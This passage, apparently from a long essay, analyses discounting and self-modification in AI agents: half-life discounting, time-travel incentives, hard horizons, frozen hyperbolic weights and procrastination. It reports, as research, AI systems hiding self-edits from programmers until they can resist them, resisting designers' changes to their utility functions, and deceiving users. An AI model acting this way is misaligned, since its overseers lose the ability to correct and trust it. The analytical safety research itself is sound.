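Critics of the proposal replied that short steps can compound. Suppose the AI can build machines that make both paperclips and copies of themselves. Each step produces enough paperclips almost immediately to be worth taking, so the AI can become very powerful without ever being patient. The AI is safer if it has to choose between making paperclips and gaining power, and if its power grows more slowly than its weights fall, because it would then lose more by delaying paperclips than it would gain from the extra power.

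They also pointed out that the AI will start a long plan if it loses nothing by doing so. The benefit may have a weight of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but an agent that maximises expected utility will take any gain, however small, if it gives up nothing for it. Steep discounting therefore deters the AI only from plans that would make it lose something in the near term.

Another worry was that such an AI might throw a brick because it wanted to, without caring that it would hit somebody two seconds later. EulersApprentice would accept that outcome, because a thrown brick is better than an AI patient enough to take over the world, and it would show the designers what was wrong with the utility function. This is a fair answer when the harm is as limited as a thrown brick, but an AI that ignores what happens in the next few minutes could also start a fire or an epidemic.

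### Searching for a way into the past

Under exponential discounting, weights grow exponentially towards the past. Yudkowsky credits Carl Shulman with the argument that an AI with a discount rate of 5 per cent a year would therefore have an almost infinite incentive to spend all its resources trying to travel back in time, perhaps by looking for wormholes into the past.

*Continually-adjusted discounted preferences*, a post by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, gives a numerical example of this. Suppose an agent discounts at 10 per cent a year and thinks there is a 0.1 per cent chance that time travel is possible. After 70 years, the current year has only about 0.1 per cent of the weight of the year in which the agent started. A 0.1 per cent chance of going back to the start is then worth about as much as staying, and from then on the agent does better to search for a time machine. The agent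 wanted its later self to do this all along, so it hasn't changed its mind.

The argument is awkward for the half-life proposal. If the AI with a half-life of one second also gave time travel a 0.1 per cent chance, it would reach the same point after ten seconds. It also wouldn't mind if the search took centuries, because the value of arriving at the start doesn't depend on when the journey begins.

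One commenter replied that the calculation should use the amount by which the agent's own search raises the chance of success, which may be far less than the chance that time travel is possible. This change delays the search but doesn't prevent it. If a year of searching adds 10⁻²⁰ to the agent's chance of enjoying an extra year at the start, searching becomes worth more than a year of ordinary life after about 437 years.

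Another commenter thought 0.1 per cent was too high by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Armstrong answered that exponential shrinkage eventually makes up for any such difference, and guessed that 100 orders of magnitude would take an extra 10,000 years. With shrinkage of 10 per cent a year, it would take only about 2,200 years. An agent that lives long enough will therefore start searching unless it gives success a probability of exactly zero.

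Armstrong proposes repeatedly rewriting the agent's utility function so that it gives the past little or no weight. The designers would compensate the agent, in utility, for anything it lost by each change. He admits that the agent could still build other agents to study time travel and bring extra resources back to the present. To make this less attractive, he suggests limiting the agent's utility with a cap that could rise over time.

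An agent that gives every year equal weight might also want a time machine, so that it could go back and invest its resources earlier. It would lose this reason if it had nothing useful to do with the extra time, whereas a discounter would value the earlier date for its own sake.

### Hard horizons

A cut-off date gives later states no weight. *Can time preferences make AI safe?* proposes one for an AI that only answers questions. Any plan to deceive its users would take time to devise and more time to benefit the AI. If the AI's utility drops permanently to zero before then, it has nothing to gain from the plan and might reveal it in return for an earlier benefit. A cut-off also removes any reason to pursue long plans that require no sacrifice, though the AI would be indifferent to them and might start one anyway.

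Yudkowsky criticises designers who want to give an AI a planning horizon of a thousand years because they can't make their mathematics work for an endless future. Such an AI would be willing to make the galaxy explode, as long as this happened at least 1,001 years later.

A defender of the cut-off replied that this might not happen if the AI's aim was to give people the world they want. People alive in year 1,000 won't want to live in a galaxy that will explode a year later, so the AI would have to prevent the explosion to satisfy them.

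Whether this works depends on what the AI counts. If it counts how satisfied people feel before the cut-off in year 1,000, it can let the galaxy explode afterwards and keep them from finding out. If it counts whether their wishes come true, the explosion matters, but then the AI no longer ignores everything after year 1,000. Even then, the AI protects later people only if earlier people care about them. If nobody alive in year 1,000 cares what happens after their grandchildren die, the AI has no reason to prevent a disaster in year 2,000.

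### Undefined totals and missing best plans

The AI that lets the galaxy explode can satisfy all four axioms, even though its preferences are unwelcome, and so can the one whose discounting has a half-life of a second. The agent that searches for a time machine can satisfy them too, if the past it hopes to reach is finite. If its weights keep growing into the past and it assigns any nonzero probability to a universe without a beginning, its expected utility may be infinite or undefined.

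An agent that can't compare two histories because their totals are undefined is incoherent, since it violates completeness. It could avoid this by ranking every infinite total above every finite one, but it would then violate continuity. If A is infinitely good, B is worth 1 unit and C is worth nothing, continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be exactly as good as B. But any gamble with a chance of A, however small, is better than B.

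The foundation with the growing fund has a different problem, which is that it has no best date to spend the money. It can still compare any two dates, just as we can compare any two numbers although there is no largest one, so its preferences satisfy the axioms. Dynamic consistency can't help, because there is no best plan to keep to. Sometimes an agent without a best plan can settle for one that is nearly as good as any other. Hutter describes an agent that doesn't discount and can collect a single reward of 1 − 1/k in year k. If it collects in year 100, it gets 0.99, and no other plan could give it as much as 1. The foundation can't settle like this, because whatever date it picks, spending about 840 years later would be a million times better.

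## Whether a discounting agent would rewrite its own preferences

The foundation with the growing fund ranks dates in the same order every year, so it would gain nothing by changing its preferences, but an agent with moving weights might gain a great deal. Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents all leave their preferences alone and differ only in how they act on them. A program that can edit itself could also make sure that its later self still wants what it wants now. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* finds almost no earlier work on such agents and suggests this is because people have little power to change what they want.

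### Replacing "now" with a date

The argument for rewriting has four steps:

1. An agent with moving weights can foresee that if it leaves its program alone, it will later rank some plans differently, because it will count delay from a later date.
2. When it decides what its later self will be like, it compares the histories that different successors would bring about, using the weights it has today.
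3. By those weights, no successor does better than one that keeps today's weight on every date.
4. So wherever its program refers to the present, the agent replaces that reference with today's date.

The agent has then frozen its weights. They are fixed weights from that day on, and it never reverses a preference again.

In 2008 a commenter on Yudkowsky's post against discount rates described an agent that would rewrite its own preferences. It gives full weight to benefits in the coming year, half weight to benefits between one year and a hundred years away, and none to anything later. Suppose that on 1 January 2030 it expects a choice between 10 units in the middle of 2040 and 15 in the middle of 2041. Both are more than a year away, so it values them at 5 and 7.5 and plans to wait. By 1 January 2040 the 10 units count in full and the 15 still count for 7.5, so it takes the 10.

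The agent can work all this out in 2030. If it rewrites itself then, it will give full weight to 2030, half weight to the years from 2031 to 2129, and no weight to later years. In 2040 it will still value the two rewards at 5 and 7.5, so it will wait.

The rewritten agent will care about nothing from 2130 onwards. To gain 1 unit in 2129, it would cut down a forest that would have been worth 100 units in 2135. If it had never rewritten itself, it would have kept the forest, because in 2129 it would have valued those 100 units at 50. It would also have kept the forest if it had rewritten itself in 2050, because its weights would then have run to the end of 2149. The agent's final preferences therefore depend on when it rewrites itself.

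(The argument doesn't settle what the agent should want for the years after 2129. In 2030 it doesn't mind, as long as those wishes never affect anything earlier. It could add a rule for breaking ties between histories that are equally good up to 2129, but it has no reason to bother.)

For an agent with the hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + t), *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* gives the frozen version as

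$$\frac{1}{1+t+m},$$

where t is the delay from the present and m is the time since the agent rewrote itself. Nine years after the rewrite, an immediate reward has a weight of 1/10 and a reward a year away has a weight of 1/11. Those are the weights the agent gave to the same two dates on the day it made the change.

The paper argues that a rational agent can't simply accept its successor's different choices. The agent's utility function already contains the weight it puts on each date, so if it were content with its successor's weights, they would be its own. This is true by definition, but some agents defer to their later selves. A woman of 30 might want herself at 70 to have whatever she will want at 70. If she expects her tastes to change, she has no reason to prevent it, because her present ranking of histories already takes account of her later wishes. The argument for freezing preferences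 applies to an agent that cares about the later outcome regardless of what its successor wants, as the agent in 2030 cares about getting the 15 units.

### A frozen hyperbola is still a hyperbola

A hyperbolic discounter generally wouldn't turn itself into an exponential one, though people on forums sometimes write that it would. The LessWrong user abramdemski (2012) pointed out in *A hypothesis concerning discounting* that it would instead fix its hyperbola to one point in time, and that its discounting would then flatten out over the rest of its life.

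The table shows how much extra an agent must receive to wait one more year for a reward it could have immediately, if it weights a reward t years away by 1/(1 + t).

| Agent | In 2030 | In 2039 | In 2129 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never rewrites itself | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewrites itself in 2030 | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| Rewrites itself in 2039 | 100% | 100% | 1.1% |

An agent that freezes its hyperbola in 2030 is moderately patient nine years later and extremely patient after a century. A constant rate would serve it badly by its 2030 weights. Suppose it may be offered two choices, one between 10 units in one year and 12 a year after that, and the other between 10 units in nine years and 12 a year after that. It values the first pair at 5 and 4, so it wants its successor to take the 10. It values the second pair at 1.00 and 1.09, so it wants its successor to wait. A successor with the frozen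 hyperbola gets both choices right, but one with a constant yearly factor δ must get one wrong, because it compares 10 with 12δ both times.

The common claim is nearly correct for beta-delta discounting. If a beta-delta agent freezes the weights it currently gives to future dates, then from tomorrow every remaining date has the same extra factor β, which cancels out of every comparison. The agent discounts exponentially from then on.

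A hyperbola might also result from a distorted sense of time. One commenter on abramdemski's post suggested that people discount exponentially over perceived time, which grows as the logarithm of real time. If a delay of t years feels like ln(1 + t), and weight falls exponentially with the felt delay, the weight is

$$e^{-\ln(1+t)}=\frac{1}{1+t}.$$

Someone who thought this compression was an error would correct her sense of time rather than freeze her discount weights, and she would then discount at a constant rate.

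An agent with a poor memory might also choose a constant discount rate. If it can't keep track of the date, it can't use weights tied to dates and has to rank rewards by their delay. By Strotz's theorem, the only such ranking that stays stable is exponential, so the agent would look for the constant rate that did the least harm, as measured by its present weights. More generally, Armstrong expects in *Closest stable alternative preferences*, a post on what unstable agents turn into, that different limits on an agent, such as storage or computing power, will lead it to different stable preferences.

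Another way to become consistent, abramdemski suggests, is to accept our later selves' weights instead of forcing them to accept our present ones. The hyperbolic agent in the table always halves the value of a reward for the first year of delay. If it expects every later self to do the same and applies that discount to every year, it discounts by a constant factor of 0.5 per year. A reward nine years away then has a weight of 1/512, compared with 1/10 under the hyperbola. Judging by its present weights, the agent would never choose this if it could control its later selves, but it might settle for it if it couldn't. He compares this to advice to live in the present, and suspects that people can settle at almost any constant rate between extreme patience and extreme impatience.

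He offered this as a guess about human psychology. He suggested that our discomfort at contradicting ourselves works as a weak form of freezing, and that this explains why hyperbolic discounting seems to fade as people mature. In the comments on the post he partly withdrew the guess, saying that he had perhaps been wrong to propose a consistency mechanism. He found it hard to believe evidence that adults are consistent, since so many people complain of being inconsistent.

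An agent that discounts by distance from its current position would rewrite itself to keep measuring distance from wherever it was at the time of the rewrite. The traveller who paid a fee in each of two towns, A and B, to switch a charity's money between their projects would permanently favour the project of whichever town it was in when it rewrote itself. If it made the change on the road, the project that goes ahead would depend on whether it had travelled more than 2.1 km. After the rewrite, it might pay the trader once to get the ticket it wants, but never again. An agent in A that is about to leave for B therefore has a reason to rewrite itself before it sets out.

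### Agents with no reason to rewrite

An agent whose weights are already fixed has no reason to rewrite its preferences to freeze them. The woman who measures distance from her house in Leeds, for example, would replace "my house" with an address and make the same choices as before. An agent that discounts delay at a constant rate also has no reason to freeze its weights, because it meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition for consistency. Discounting distance in space at a constant rate does not ensure consistency for an agent that can move freely.

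An agent that cares only about the present moment also has no reason to rewrite itself, even though the weights it gives to different times change completely from one moment to the next. None of its possible successors can affect anything it cares about now, so it ranks them all equally. It knows that tomorrow it will care only about tomorrow, but it has no present objection to that, so it won't rewrite itself if doing so takes any effort.

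The pressure on an agent to rewrite its preferences depends on how much it stands to lose by keeping them. Armstrong observes in *Closest stable alternative preferences* that an agent making a single decision is under no pressure to become more consistent, while one making trillions of related decisions is under a lot. An agent whose discount weights drift only slightly may reasonably tolerate the drift, because a small drift limits its loss.

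### Preserving a goal by changing the program

AI researchers have mostly studied self-modification to find out whether a machine would keep the goals its makers gave it. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification, because an agent that changes its goal will usually do less to achieve the goal it has now.

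The freezing argument, in which the agent wants to edit itself right away, is an application of Omohundro's reasoning, although the two seem to conflict. An agent with moving weights has the word "now" in its program, and that word refers to a different date each day. The agent's ranking of histories therefore changes if it leaves the program alone, so it has to change the program to keep the ranking.

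Omohundro does allow exceptions in which a system would want to change its utility function. For example, an agent vulnerable to blackmail might give itself a strong dislike of yielding to threats, if potential blackmailers could see the change. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* extends this to discounting by treating the agent's later selves as other agents whose behaviour the agent wants to improve. The analogy is loose, because a blackmailer gives up after observing the agent's new preferences, whereas the later self has the preferences that the agent installed.

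Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument for goal preservation into theorems. They imagine a program that plays chess through a text interface and is rewarded for winning. A bug in the interface lets the program replace its utility function with one that gives the maximum score whatever happens. They ask what three kinds of agent would do in this situation.

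- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. It makes the replacement, and no longer has any reason to play well.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will choose all its later actions. It sees no difference between editing itself and not doing so, and may damage itself by accident.
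- A realistic agent judges the future by its current utility function and correctly predicts how its edited self would behave. It leaves the bug alone, because its edited self would win fewer games.

Their main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. The proof is by induction. Suppose the current policy is optimal by the original function. If it installed a successor that would respond badly to something that might happen, installing the original policy would have been strictly better, contradicting the supposition. The guarantee covers only situations the agent can reach by following its policies, so a successor might contain instructions for absurd behaviour in situations that never arise.

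The theorem assumes a constant discount factor, so it doesn't directly cover weights that shift as time passes. But the step in the proof needs only a single function of histories for judging every successor, and the weights on the day of the rewrite define one. If a best plan exists, a realistic agent that discounts hyperbolically would choose a first successor that is optimal by that day's weights, and that successor would preserve those weights from then on.

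The other two kinds of agent wouldn't reliably freeze their preferences. An ignorant discounter, like a naive one, expects its later self to carry out its present plan, so it sees nothing to fix. A hedonistic discounter would welcome whatever weights made the future look best when it arrived.

Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will also try to stop its designers from changing its original utility function, even if they specified it wrongly. Designers who dislike a machine's discount function would therefore do better to change it before the machine can freeze it.

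### Putting off the rewrite

All this assumes that the agent can rewrite its preferences and loses nothing by doing so. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* lists several reasons why an AI might leave its weights as they are. Its makers may have blocked changes to its utility function. It may be able to edit itself but hide this from its programmers until it is strong enough to resist them. It may also be too busy collecting distant resources. Because the universe is expanding, each nanosecond of delay would put some of them out of reach forever, so the AI might collect first and edit itself later.

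The paper also suggests that an agent may not want to change, and compares such an agent to someone who is drawn to very charitable people but dislikes being neglected for strangers. She might not want to remove the dislike, because that would make her a different person. The comparison doesn't fit the discounting agent very well, because freezing changes none of the preferences it has today.

The effort of rewriting itself is a more serious obstacle for the kind of agent that most needs to change. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) studies how people with beta-delta preferences handle tasks that, like rewriting oneself, take immediate effort and bring a benefit in every later period. Suppose an agent gives today full weight and every later day half weight, and has 100 days left after today. Rewriting itself will take 6 units of effort on the day it does so and bring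 4 units of benefit a day from the next day on.

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Rewrite today | −6 + ½ × 400 = 194 |
| Rewrite tomorrow | ½ × (−6 + 396) = 195 |
| Rewrite in two days | ½ × (−6 + 392) = 193 |
| Never rewrite | 0 |

Tomorrow is the best day for the agent to rewrite its preferences. When tomorrow comes, the agent repeats the calculation with one day fewer and again finds that the next day is best. If it always believes that it will act the next day, it never acts, although rewriting immediately would have been almost as good as the plan it kept making. The size of the total benefit hardly matters, because each day the agent compares the 3 units it saves by delaying the cost with the 2 units it loses by giving up a day of benefit.

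A sophisticated agent does better, rewriting itself by tomorrow at the latest. It would accept a delay of one day but not of two, so if it predicts that it won't rewrite itself tomorrow, it does so today.

A completely naive agent, on the other hand, wouldn't plan a rewrite, because it doesn't expect its preferences to change. To postpone the rewrite for ever, an agent must foresee its reversals well enough to want to prevent them, but still be too optimistic about tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin call this partial naivety, and describe it by the weight the agent expects to put on the future when it decides later. In this example the true weight is 0.5. If the agent expects it to be above 0.6, it predicts that it will rewrite itself tomorrow, because with that weight it would lose more than it saved by waiting another day. So it waits today, and makes the same mistake every day. O'Donoghue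 and Rabin prove that severe procrastination on any particular task requires a minimum amount of naivety, but that any amount, however small, is enough to cause it on some task.

*Doing It Now or Later*, an earlier paper by O'Donoghue and Rabin, shows that when the burden of a task is immediate, a tiny preference for the present can severely harm a naive person but not a sophisticated one. Suppose an agent gives the future 99 per cent of the weight of the present, and rewriting its preferences imposes an immediate burden of 600 units for a benefit of 4 a day. Delaying the rewrite by a day saves 6 units and loses 3.96, so the agent delays, even if it has thousands of days ahead of it.

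Having more options can make an agent worse off. Suppose the first agent, which gives the future half weight, can also apply a quick patch that loses it 2 units immediately and gains it 3 a day afterwards. If the patch were the only option, the agent would apply it at once, because it values patching today at 148 and patching tomorrow at 147.5. But it values a full rewrite tomorrow at 195, so it plans that instead and keeps putting it off. It would apply the patch only when five days were left. Similarly, a person may fail to choose any pension because she keeps planning to look for the best one.

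The trap depends on the agent having to take the loss from the rewrite on the day it decides. If it can instead give an order today for a rewrite tomorrow, and its later self can't cancel that order, the order is worth 195 to it and it gives the order immediately. A computer program might well be able to do this, so endless postponement is less likely for a machine than for a person.

The model predicts that people who foresee their own bias will do a task sooner than people who don't. Cerrone and Lades (2017), in *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination*, found the opposite. They classified participants as sophisticated or naive by whether they foresaw their bias, then asked them to do a task requiring real effort on one of three dates. The sophisticated participants did it significantly later. One experiment with human volunteers is weak evidence about machines, but it gives some reason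 to doubt that foresight alone prevents delay.

### Deposits, rules and bargains

An agent that can't rewrite itself, or hasn't yet done so, can try to control its later self in other ways, the most familiar of which is a commitment. The agent in the first money pump abandoned its plan on day 10 because it then valued waiting at only 7.5 and the smaller reward at 10. If it had already given someone a deposit of 3 units, to be returned on day 10 only if it waited, waiting would have been worth 10.5 to it that day and it would have waited. The agent loses nothing if the deposit works, but it needs someone it can trust to hold it.

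*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* suggests a harsher approach, in which an AI could make its later self less intelligent or cut off some of its information. The later self would know that its predecessor had been better placed to decide, and might follow the old plan for fear of making a bad mistake. This works only if the predecessor can foresee most of the situations its successor will face, and the weakened successor may make poor decisions about anything the plan doesn't cover.

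Personal rules need no outside help. Ainslie (2008), in *Procrastination*, a talk by a psychiatrist who has long studied hyperbolic discounting, links them with bargaining between a person's present and future motives and with the "bundling" of prospective rewards. Suppose an agent with daily weights of 1/(1 + t) can have 10 units now or 18 tomorrow, and will face the same choice again in 10, 20 and 30 days. Taken alone, today's options are worth 10 and 9, so it takes the 10. If it believes that it will do on the later occasions whatever it does today, it has to compare four smaller rewards with four larger ones:

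$$10+\tfrac{10}{11}+\tfrac{10}{21}+\tfrac{10}{31}\approx 11.71,\qquad \tfrac{18}{2}+\tfrac{18}{12}+\tfrac{18}{22}+\tfrac{18}{32}\approx 11.88.$$

The agent now prefers to wait. The rule lasts only as long as the agent believes that today's choice is connected to later ones. If it decides that today is a special case and that it will start waiting next time, the two options are worth 10 and 9 again. Freezing its weights today is more secure and, by today's weights, slightly better. The agent then takes the 10 now and the 18 on each later occasion, which is worth 12.88.

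Bargaining between selves is harder because the later self moves last. Yudkowsky had said that non-exponential discounters must wage war on their future selves. A commenter replied that two selves with different preferences don't have to fight any more than two people do, and that they could make a bargain and have a third party enforce it. Without enforcement, though, the earlier self has little bargaining power, because once it has done its part, the later self can take the benefit and do what it likes. The commenter thought that some less orthodox decision theories might give the earlier self more power, by letting each self reason about what the other would decide in its place, but didn't claim to know how such a game would end.

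In *Closest stable alternative preferences*, Armstrong describes two ways for an idealised agent to stop losing money without settling its preferences in advance. It can make an "ultra choice", a single choice among all possible ways of responding to everything it might observe. For a discounter, this is equivalent to freezing its weights on the day of the choice. Or the agent can keep its changeable preferences but remember its past decisions, and depart from those preferences whenever following them would complete a losing cycle.

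These methods can lead to different results. Suppose the traveller is in A and holds A's ticket. If it makes an ultra choice there, it keeps that ticket for good. If it only remembers its decisions, it pays 1 unit for B's ticket when it reaches B, because that trade doesn't complete a cycle. Back in A, it refuses to trade again, because it would end up with its original ticket and less money, so B gets the project. An agent that only avoids cycles of trades that lose money therefore settles on preferences that depend on which offers came first. Armstrong thinks researchers who call an agent's design unstable should also ask which stable design it would arrive at and whether that design keeps the features they wanted.

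### Desires that refer to the agent itself

An agent with moving weights has to edit itself because it cares about what happens near itself or soon after the present. Philosophers call such desires indexical because what they refer to depends on who has them, and where and when. If the agent copies an indexical desire word for word into a successor, the successor will want something else. Suppose an agent in Leeds cares about floods near itself and builds a successor in Lima with the same program. The successor will care about floods in Lima. By its own weights, the first agent should have built a successor that cares about floods in Leeds.

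In a 2025 forum discussion about the goals of advanced AI, participants disagreed about how far this problem extends. One argued that an AI that wants there to be more human lives will build successors that want the same, but an AI that is averse to committing murder itself need not pass on that aversion, since it could leave the act to another machine. He compared this to a person who is disgusted by picking up insects but is happy to have someone else do it.

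The other main participant agreed that non-indexical desires survive self-modification more easily, and gave the example of wanting the world to keep a certain property continuously. But he thought some desires about oneself might survive too. If I want to be a good friend to you and I build a robot that murders you, I have been a bad friend even though I didn't pull the trigger. A sense of responsibility for what one builds could give the agent a reason to pass the desire on. He wasn't sure whether this notion of responsibility would hold up under scrutiny, or whether he was just translating "I want to be a good friend" into "I want you to thrive". His opponent accepted that responsibility could add a lot of stability, but suspected that the versions with the fewest loopholes would be desires about consequences.

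This idea of responsibility doesn't seem to help an agent with moving weights. Even if the agent takes responsibility for its successor's acts, it has to judge them by the weights it has on the day it builds the successor. A third participant noted more generally that an agent that uses one utility function in some situations and another in others has an incentive, while using the first, to edit its program so that it always uses the first. An agent with moving weights has this incentive every day.

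An agent that replaces "now" with a date can easily leave another indexical in its preferences. In the formula 1/(1 + t + m), m is the time since the rewrite, and *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* points out that relativity makes this ambiguous. Suppose an AI freezes its weights, measures m by its own clock, and sends a copy of itself on a journey that takes 50 years by the Earth's clocks and 30 by the copy's. When the copy returns, the two can have 100 units at once or 102.5 in a year. The AI that stayed on Earth uses m = 50, values the later reward at 102.5 × 51/52, or 100.5, and prefers to wait. The copy uses m = 30, values it at 102.5 × 31/32, or 99.3, and prefers the 100 now. They disagree even though they started with the same program and have learnt nothing that bears on the choice. To prevent this, the original AI would have had to specify a particular clock, such as the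 Earth's, when it rewrote itself.
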